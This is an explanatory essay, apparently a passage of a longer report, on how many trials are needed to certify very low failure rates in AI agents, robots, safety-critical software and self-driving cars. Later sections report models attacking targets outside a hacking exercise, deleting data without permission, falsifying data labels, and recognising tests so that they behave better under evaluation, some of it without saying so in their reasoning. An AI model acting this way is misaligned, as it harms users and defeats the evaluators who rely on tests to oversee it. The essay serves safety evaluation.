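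Some policies that roboticists already use can avoid the problem. One technique, action chunking, commits the robot to several actions at a time without looking at the results in between, so in effect the robot copies a series of short fixed plans. Another, the diffusion policy, generates actions by a random process instead of computing a single best action. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking improved them further. Ordinary cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of nearby situations. Without such a spread, for some unstable systems no method that learns only by watching can avoid exponential growth.

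### Questions with many correct answers

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions, but a learner that copies demonstrations needs to produce only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, by Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), studies this case. They assume that the learner has a finite list of candidate rules for what counts as correct, one of which is true. The learner sees questions with demonstrated answers but gets no scores for its own attempts.

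If the demonstrator always answers correctly, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of its success rate grows as 1/ε, but the number can grow as fast as 1/ε² if the demonstrator sometimes errs. Language models are usually trained on examples by making the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. This method can fail here because it trains the model to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, which may be much more complicated than the rule for correctness.

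*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) finds that learning from an imperfect demonstrator takes far fewer demonstrations if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts. The required number then grows as 1/ε again. With a million candidate rules, the paper's formula gives about 7,000 demonstrations for a gap of 1% and 70 million for a gap of one in a million.

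Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers and a demonstrator who picks the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, where ε is small. A learner that must give one answer has to work out which one the demonstrator favours. At 95% confidence, this takes about 1,700 demonstrations if ε is 1%, and about 170 billion if ε is one in a million. A learner that may give two answers can give both without estimating anything.

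Chakraborty and Ma call this a change from an estimation problem to a coverage problem. The lock involves a similar change, because to open it, the right combination only has to be among those tried, whereas certifying it requires a bound on a rate. Extra answers are useful only if someone can pick out the right one afterwards. A programmer can run two candidate programs against a set of tests, but the bank can't send the plumber's money to two accounts.

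### One demonstration after long training

Robots can sometimes learn a new task from one demonstration, even when the objects start in different places. An early example is *One-Shot Imitation Learning* by Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017). Its system received one demonstration of a new arrangement of block towers, then had to build the same towers with a simulated robot arm from a different starting position.

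It could do this because it had already trained on 140 other stacking tasks with 1,000 recorded runs each, or 140,000 runs in all. It had learned what stacking tasks have in common, such as finding the next block and the block to put it on, so the single demonstration only had to show which towers to build. People rely on earlier experience too, and someone who has never seen a combination lock might need more than one demonstration to learn that only the digits matter.

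The system performed almost perfectly on tasks with few stages and less well on longer ones. The training runs came from a hand-written program that often failed on the hardest tasks. Duan and colleagues tested each task in 100 starting configurations, so even a perfect score on one task would only have put the system's failure rate on that task below about 3%.

### Copying in order to stay safe

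An agent that learns by trial and error may have to take a harmful action to find out that it is harmful. Copying a careful demonstrator can avoid this, and several methods based on this idea come with formal guarantees.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator for settings where nothing resets after a mistake. It starts with a large set of models of the demonstrator and updates each model's probability as it watches. At every step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to it. If one of these models gives action A 90% and action B 10%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator takes A with probability 50% and B with probability 10%. In the remaining 40% of cases, it lets the demonstrator choose and learns from the choice.

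In the paper's toy simulation, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 models. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,000 recommendations, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs, but that result only shows that fewer than 14% of such runs would lose a client.

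Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests become rarer over time, and that events that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. Nobody has to list the dangerous events or measure their probabilities. The theorem gives a reason to expect safety but no usable failure rate, because a one-in-a-million event under the demonstrator could be more likely under the imitator. The theorem's bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With the toy example's settings, the bound exceeds 100%, even for a single step, unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below 1 in 10^(10¹⁶).

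The proof assumes that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. It also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chooses it. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator is safe. If the demonstrator misdirects one payment in a thousand, a perfect imitator will misdirect payments at the same rate.

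*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) takes a stricter approach. Its planner uses an action only where past runs prove that the action works. If a fact was true every time the demonstrator took an action, the planner treats that fact as a requirement for the action. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After this one run, the planner will send the truck from A to B only if the package is at B. It drops that requirement after a run in which the truck makes the same trip with the package elsewhere.

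Plans made in this way cannot fail if each action always has the same effect in the same state and the planner can see the whole state. However, the planner will sometimes refuse a task because it finds no plan, even though one exists. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the rate of these refusals below ε grows roughly as 1/ε. For a truck with three locations and one package, the formula gives about 7,300 demonstrations for a refusal rate of 5%, and about 360 million for a rate of one in a million. A bank might accept refusals in 5% of orders, because clerks could handle those, but it would not accept misdirected payments at that rate.

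The formula covers the worst case, and far fewer demonstrations can be enough in practice. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method so that what the planner learns about one truck applies to all trucks. In twelve test domains from a planning competition, the extended method recovered the true rules from at most two demonstrations.

Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. The jamming lock violates them, because the same digits sometimes open it and sometimes don't. The planner would treat the demonstrated combination as certain to work, but the plan would fail as often as the lock jams, and that rate is unknown.

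### Asking before an irreversible step

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor before it acts and must avoid irreversible mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over many steps is the product of its chances at each step.

They first prove that asking for help isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. To get a positive result, they assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. The agent can then ask mainly when a situation is unfamiliar. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps at which it asks approaches zero, and so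 does its total extra risk compared with the mentor.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to do useful work. It illustrates the need for a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying them. A competent mentor can tell the agent which action to take, just as the owner of the lock can tell someone the combination.

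The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful, because the bound on the agent's average loss per step falls more slowly when describing a situation takes more numbers. If it takes ten numbers, reducing the bound tenfold requires 10²² times as many steps.

Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, who may also make mistakes. To use their results to certify the agent, the bank would need to know the mentor's failure rate, and human records are usually too short to establish it. A clerk making 200 payments a day would take about 60 years to make three million.

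### Achieving a low error and certifying it

A copy may be good enough long before anyone can show that it is. In 2008, Balcan and colleagues distinguished the number of examples needed to reach an error below ε from the number needed to guarantee that the error is below ε. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of methods in which the learner chooses its own examples, describes this distinction.

Suppose the bank requires a second signature for payments above a certain amount. A learner knows that this threshold lies between €0 and €1 million and that payments are spread evenly over this range, and it may ask about any amount. By halving the range with each question, it can locate the threshold to within €1 in 20 questions, and will then misclassify at most about one payment in a million. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses such a threshold as its standard example of efficient learning,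 where about log(1/ε) chosen examples replace about 1/ε random ones.

In this case the learner can also guarantee a bound on its error, but only because the rule is known to be a single threshold. Suppose instead that the bank either requires a second signature only for amounts within some band or never requires one. If there is a band and it covers 1% of the range, the learner can find it with about 100 evenly spaced questions, then use 30 more to locate its edges precisely enough for an error of one in a million.

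If there is no band, a learner that stops after 100 questions and answers "no band" has zero error. However, it can't guarantee an error below one in a million, because a narrow band could lie between the amounts it asked about. Ruling out every band that covers more than one payment in a million takes about a million questions. Similarly, a bank whose agent has a short failure-free record can't show that the agent is perfect, even if it is.

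*Activized Learning* (2011) argues that a learning method that needs fewer examples is better whether or not anyone can verify the improvement in a particular case. This view is reasonable for a developer choosing how to train an agent, but a bank that has to convince a regulator also needs the verification.

For a copied policy, the bank could certify part of the failure rate by checking new orders for situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. If three million new orders contain none, at 95% confidence fewer than one order in a million involves an unfamiliar situation. Testing the agent directly would require just as many orders, but this check may be faster because software can compare each order with the demonstrations without waiting for customers to complain. The check limits only how often the copier departs from the demonstrator, so the bank needs separate evidence of the demonstrator's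 own failure rate.

The gap between copying and measuring narrows if someone knows exactly how the world responds to every action. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in that case, imitating a demonstrator and estimating the demonstrator's performance are closely linked. With an exact simulator, the bank could calculate the copy's failure rate without running any trials. If it also knew that the copy was within ε of the demonstrator, it would know the demonstrator's failure rate to within ε. This doesn't help with the lock, because an exact simulator would have to include the jam rate, which is unknown.

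Even a fixed plan is hard to certify if it leads into conditions that nobody has observed. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot whose planned movements work in a simulator that differs from the real machine. The only data from the real machine are a few isolated movements. Two different machines can fit these data perfectly and still behave very differently once the plan reaches a state that the data don't cover. A method that must be right about both machines can either issue no certificate or predict a range of outcomes too wide to be useful.

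To get a useful certificate, an engineer has to supply an outside assumption about how quickly the simulator's error can change between states. The robot's recorded movements can disprove this assumption, but they can't confirm it for states the robot has never visited.

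## Why long tasks and varied conditions change the number of trials

The requirement of three million failure-free trials applies when each trial is a whole payment order, all the orders come from one set of operating conditions, and the agent acts the same way in the test as in use. Otherwise, the number can fall to a few dozen or rise into the trillions, and in some cases no number of trials is enough.

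### Tasks made of steps

The money goes astray if the agent gets any step of a payment order wrong. Suppose an order has ten steps, which fail independently at rates p₁ to p₁₀. If the bank tests each step separately n times, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ × … × (1 − p₁₀)ⁿ = (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the failure rate of the whole order. This is the same expression as for n complete orders, so each step needs three million trials. The bank does just as much work as if it had tested three million whole orders.

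Splitting a task into steps reduces the number of trials far more when harm requires every step to succeed. Suppose a criminal tries to use the bank's agent to empty a customer's account, which takes four steps in a fixed order: finding the account, getting a login code, raising the transfer limit and sending the money. Testers can set up the situation at the start of each step and see whether the agent completes it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests of this kind and ask how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task at least once exceeds some limit.

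Their main example has ten trials at each of four milestones, all unsuccessful. The record is real: two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, produced it in 2024 on a task called "Implement paper". The limit is a 1% chance of completion, and the confidence level is 97.5%. The calculation first asks how high the four success rates could be without making the record too improbable. If they are equal, the highest value p satisfies

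(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 8.8%.

The number of attempts for which the chance of completing the task stays below 1% depends on whether an unsuccessful attempt erases the agent's progress. If it sends the agent back to the start, the agent needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of p⁴, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts, such a run can begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The chance of that is 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the same record is enough to show a chance below 1% for only 10 attempts.

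More testing widens the gap between tasks that reset after each failure and tasks that keep progress. With 40 unsuccessful trials per milestone, the record covers 37,061 attempts if each failure resets the task and 37 if progress is kept. The table shows how much testing is needed to cover a million attempts at the same confidence level, with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of completion. The middle row applies the paper's formula to a task with one checkpoint halfway through.

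| What an unsuccessful attempt erases | Chance of completion in B attempts | Unsuccessful trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | about B·p⁴ | 1,200 |
| Progress since the halfway checkpoint | about (B·p²)²/2 | 31,000 |
| Nothing | about (B·p)⁴/24 | 16 million |

A bank that locks the session after every wrong step can therefore justify a much stronger claim from the same test than a bank that lets the user continue.

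In the first row, 40 short trials are used to show that a complete run succeeds less than once in 16,600 tries, while showing this directly would take about 61,000 complete runs. The smaller number is enough only if the success rates that testers measure from prepared situations are at least as high as the rates in use, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the trials don't test it.

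Multiplying the success rates for each milestone gives the wrong answer if the successes share a cause. Suppose one session in 100 has a software flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and no attempt succeeds otherwise. Trials in fresh sessions will show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, multiplying gives a success rate of one in 10,000, but the agent will complete the task in one session in 100.

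The agent may also complete a task by a route that the testers didn't plan for. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with complete runs on ten tasks, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When every correct final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven, and the milestone method underestimated the success rate. For a dangerous task, an underestimate would make the agent seem safer than it is. The researchers had chosen tasks whose steps depend closely on one another, which should have favoured the method.

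### Many environments

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher one for some customers. If a bank does equal business in 20 countries, an agent that misdirects one payment in a million overall could make all its mistakes in one country, where the rate would be 20 in a million. To certify a rate of one in a million separately in each country, the bank needs three million failure-free payments from each, or 60 million in all, if results from one country are no evidence about the others.

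Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that a tester can't avoid this growth in general. To estimate the failure rate to within ε in each of m unrelated environments takes on the order of m/ε² trials. Their proof gives each environment its own coin, with a slight bias whose direction is random. Working out the direction takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and tossing one coin reveals nothing about the others. A tester who wants to know only the worst environment's rate saves nothing, because any of the m could be the worst. (The square appears because the coins are nearly fair. For failure rates near zero, the cost per environment is the smaller count in "How many failure-free trials a small failure rate requires".)

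Real environments usually overlap. Suppose 90% of each country's orders are of kinds that occur everywhere in the same proportions, and the other 10% are peculiar to that country. Three million orders from one country then consist of 2.7 million common orders and 300,000 local ones. If the agent treats a common order the same way wherever it comes from, all 20 countries can share the first group. The bank needs

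2.7 million + 20 × 0.3 million = 8.7 million orders,

instead of 60 million.

Wu and colleagues measure overlap with a quantity called the χ²-radius. The tester draws every trial from a single mix of orders q, then weights the results to estimate the rate in each environment. If environment i produces order x with probability pᵢ(x), the weight is pᵢ(x)/q(x). Large weights make an estimate noisy, and the average squared weight is

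Σ pᵢ(x)² / q(x) = 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q).

The χ²-radius V is the largest χ² among the environments when the tester has chosen q to make that largest value as small as possible. The required number of trials is then on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of error. Identical environments have V = 0. If m environments share nothing, 1 + V equals m and the full cost returns. In the example with 20 countries, the best mix draws about a third of its orders from the local kinds, and 1 + V is about 1.8. Estimating all 20 failure rates therefore costs about twice as much as estimating one, apart from the logarithm.

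Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm of m is unavoidable, even when the environments overlap heavily. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable as long as the tester's mix doesn't make any environment's orders extremely rare. It is an open question whether the dependence on V is unavoidable without that condition.

The tester can calculate any of this only by knowing the environments in advance. A bank that has counted last year's orders by country still can't compute the overlap with a market it has not yet entered.

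### Errors hidden among untested inputs

Some requirements apply to every possible input, however rare. Wu and colleagues show that estimating the number of inputs on which a system fails can be infeasible, even for simple systems.

Suppose an order is a string of 40 binary digits, so about 1.1 trillion orders are possible. By their theorem, no method that tries 274 million orders can reliably estimate the number of failing orders to within 500. In the proof, the tester gets one of two agents with equal probability. The first never fails, and the second fails on a randomly placed block of 1,001 consecutive orders. The chance that any of the 274 million tries lands in the block is at most one in four. If none does, the tester sees only successes and has to give the same estimate for both agents. An estimate of 500 or less is more than 500 too low for the second agent, and a higher estimate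 is more than 500 too high for the first. The tester is therefore wrong at least three times in eight.

Knowing that the agent is a small program doesn't help, because the second agent only has to check whether an order lies between two numbers, which takes very little code. The theorem still applies when the tester runs more trials than there are digits in a complete description of the program.

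If every order is equally likely in use, the second agent fails about once in 1.1 billion orders. Excluding that rate already takes more than three billion trials by the rule of three, so the theorem makes ordinary certification no harder. It matters in practice when somebody chooses the inputs. A fraudster who finds one failing order can submit it repeatedly, so the failure rate under last year's mix of orders does not limit the loss.

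Structure can make such errors easy to find. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which checks whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that the system computes some parity function, five random trials have a 97% chance of exposing a wrong one. Nobody has identified a rule that would spread a language model's errors so evenly.

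### Stated confidence

A bank might let its agent pay without approval when the agent reports that it is almost certain, and send the remaining orders to a clerk. This works only if the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so it differs from the failure rate. An agent that misdirects one payment in ten has no calibration error if it always states 90% confidence. If it never failed but always stated 99%, its calibration error would be one percentage point.

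*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that when an AI system fails at a low rate ε, detecting a calibration error of about the same size takes on the order of 1/ε checked answers. Suppose an agent reports a one in a million chance of error on every order but errs on two in a million. Over 100,000 orders, it will probably make no mistakes, just like an agent whose report is correct. The bank needs at least millions of orders to tell them apart.

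Estimating the size of the calibration error is much more expensive. The tester has to group answers by stated confidence and measure the gap in each group. With B groups and m checked answers, two errors compete:

- wide groups average away real differences, which causes an error of up to about L/B, where L limits how fast the gap can change as stated confidence changes;
- small groups contain few failures, which causes an error of about √(εB/m).

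The best choice of B leaves a total error of about (Lε/m)^(1/3). To reduce this to a fixed fraction of ε, the tester needs on the order of L/ε² answers. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is roughly a trillion answers, compared with millions for detection. Wang also proves a nearly matching lower bound for testers who take the answers as they come.

According to Wang, testers who choose which confidence levels to check can bring the number of trials needed for estimation back to the order of 1/ε. The proof is incomplete. It assumes that the gap can be close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence levels, because there is an upper limit on how fast the gap changes. But that limit doesn't require the gap to change at all, and for a well-calibrated agent the gap is close to zero at every confidence level.

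Another of Wang's theorems covers self-evaluation, where a model or another AI judges the model's answers and nobody checks them against the truth. Two situations can produce identical questions, answers and stated confidence while the calibration error is zero in one and very large in the other. An estimate made without checked answers is the same in both, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. Wang summarises this as "zero information", but the theorem covers only the worst case and leaves open whether self-evaluation is useful for a particular model whose past answers someone has checked.

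Wang's experiments provide little support for the stronger reading. In most comparisons, the models' stated confidence did not correlate significantly with the size of the calibration gap. However, several of the reported correlations have exactly the significance level that three data points would give, and a sample that small is unlikely to reveal a correlation even if one exists.

### Test conditions that differ from use

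All these counts concern the conditions of the test. To apply a certificate to actual use, the bank also has to bound the difference between the two. The standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any group of orders. Wu and colleagues use the fact that

|failure rate in use − failure rate in the test| ≤ total variation distance.

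Suppose one in 10,000 orders in use has a new invoice format that the test omits. The distance is then at least 1/10,000, and if the agent mishandles every such invoice, its failure rate is 100 times the bank's threshold. Testing the old formats another billion times would not reveal the problem. This formula adds at most one in a million to the certified rate only if the test conditions match use to within one order in a million.

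A few words in the instructions can change the rate more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its language models, includes simulated hacking exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran. The model attacked internet targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A failure rate certified with the second wording would not hold for a customer who uses the first.

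OpenAI tried to reduce the mismatch by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the replays, or 0.063%, for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the models for different tasks.

The replays also used another program to simulate the replies from the model's software tools, a difference from the originals that the choice of tasks couldn't fix. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models.

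### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. Suppose an agent recognises a share *a* of its trials as tests and never fails in those, but fails at the threshold rate p₀ in the other trials and in use. It will have a failure-free record with a probability of (1 − (1 − a)p₀)ⁿ, so the required number of trials becomes

n ≈ 3 / ((1 − a)p₀).

A threshold of one in a million requires 6 million trials if the agent recognises half of them as tests, and 300 million if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough.

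The tester usually doesn't know *a*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these figures measure the ability to recognise a test. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then changes its behaviour.

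This uncertainty already affects how evaluators interpret low failure rates. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception before its release. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained the harm false labels would cause. By the rule of three, the second result puts the rate below about one in 6,700 under those instructions. But across Apollo's tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because of this awareness and because Apollo had only three days to test the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator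 declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high score on Li and colleagues' benchmark doesn't imply that a model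 behaves very differently when it recognises a test.

Discarding the trials in which a model mentions a test may not solve the problem. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add a harmless kind of annotation to their programs more often in test-like situations. They then resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The model still used the annotations 7% more often in test-like situations, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65%. A tester therefore can't estimate *a* just by counting how often a model mentions the test. The experiment doesn't show how common such gaps are in ordinary models, because these models were deliberately trained to have one.

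## Operating records of safety-critical software and self-driving cars

Engineers tried to show very low failure rates from operating records long before anyone tested AI agents. The two best-documented cases are the software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery, and self-driving cars. In 1993, two papers argued that the failure rates required of safety-critical software were too low to confirm before a system entered service. In 2016, two researchers forecast similar difficulties for self-driving cars, and driverless cars have now driven enough miles to check that forecast.

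### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Officially, the number didn't apply to software faults because, according to the certification guidelines, no available method could support it.

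By the rule of three, certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

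These times assume that testing runs no faster than real use, which may not be true of every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. They saw little use for this in flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs a second. They also noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

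Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test enough either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which each repair lowered a program's failure rate. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and makes less difference when fixed. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

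### An even chance of another failure-free period

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely it is to run for another t hours. The answer depends on a prior, and they first chose a very open one that gives every failure rate λ from zero upwards the same weight. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after the test the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over this density gives

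∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running for a million. A program must already have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running for another billion without one.

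This agrees with the rule of three, because the same density puts 95% of the probability on rates below 3/t₀. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, and it is pessimistic because it gives so much weight to high rates. But a moderately more optimistic prior doesn't change much. If the weight falls as 1/√λ, the chance of another failure-free period as long as the test rises from 50% to 71%, and the program has an even chance of running without failure for three times as long as the test. After a 1,000-hour test, that is 3,000 hours, and the billion-hour target is still more than 300,000 times longer.

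Only a very strong prior closes such a gap, and then the test adds almost nothing. In one of their examples, an assessor who has tested a program for 1,000 hours wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. One prior that leads to this conclusion already put that chance at 46%, and the test raised it to 50%.

A developer's past successes provide only modest support for such a prior. If n earlier products all met their targets and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%, which leaves one chance in 12 that the new product misses its target, possibly by a wide margin.

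### Why redundant versions fail together

Engineers make very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several of each. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version is wrong with probability p, and the versions fail independently, the probability of this is

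3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

If p is one in a million, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Testing the three versions separately takes about three million trials each, or nine million in all, while certifying the combined rate directly would take a trillion.

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. If they always failed in pairs, the system would fail on up to 1.5 inputs in a million, 500,000 times as often as with independent failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

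One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has a smudged account number, and two payment agents from different developers each misread a random 10% of the smudged numbers and no others. Each agent is wrong on one invoice in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one invoice in 100 million. Instead, both are wrong on 1% of the smudged invoices, or one invoice in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often, even though neither developer copied the other's mistakes.

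Measuring joint failures directly raises the original problem again. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. Experiments with several versions have found that redundancy can still make a system more reliable, but the engineer can't calculate the improvement from the versions' separate failure rates.

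### The view from 2011

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The emergency shutdown system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a newer British design called for 10⁻⁹.

Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. But confidence in the results then depended on the simulator and on the program that judges whether each answer is right, and an error in either can make a bad system look perfect. Littlewood and Strigini also regretted that the industry hadn't collected evidence on its own methods, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

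They objected to the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, often quoted as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest failure rate anyone can support depends on the system and on how much evidence the testers can gather. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claimed rate, including doubts about the assumptions behind it.

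Some products are very reliable, and their operating records can eventually show it. The 1993 paper mentions American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. That evidence came from running many switches for a long time, after the telephone company had already accepted the risk of installing them.

### A forecast for self-driving cars

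Cars can fail more often than airliners and still match what people accept, because human drivers crash more often. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Treating each mile as a trial, they used the same formula as for any failure-free test:

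n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A car that drives this far without a death has shown only that its fatality rate is no higher than the human one. To show an improvement, the test must distinguish two nonzero rates. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate, the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence is about

n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

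The required distance is about 11 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer, which is 41 times the failure-free distance. It rises to 215 billion miles for a car that is 5% safer, because it grows with the inverse square of the difference in safety.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
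| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock considered these numbers optimistic because they had treated the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

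Kalra and Paddock also converted the distances into years, assuming a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Jones is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. A developer with 100,000 cars on public roads has also already deployed them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before deployment.

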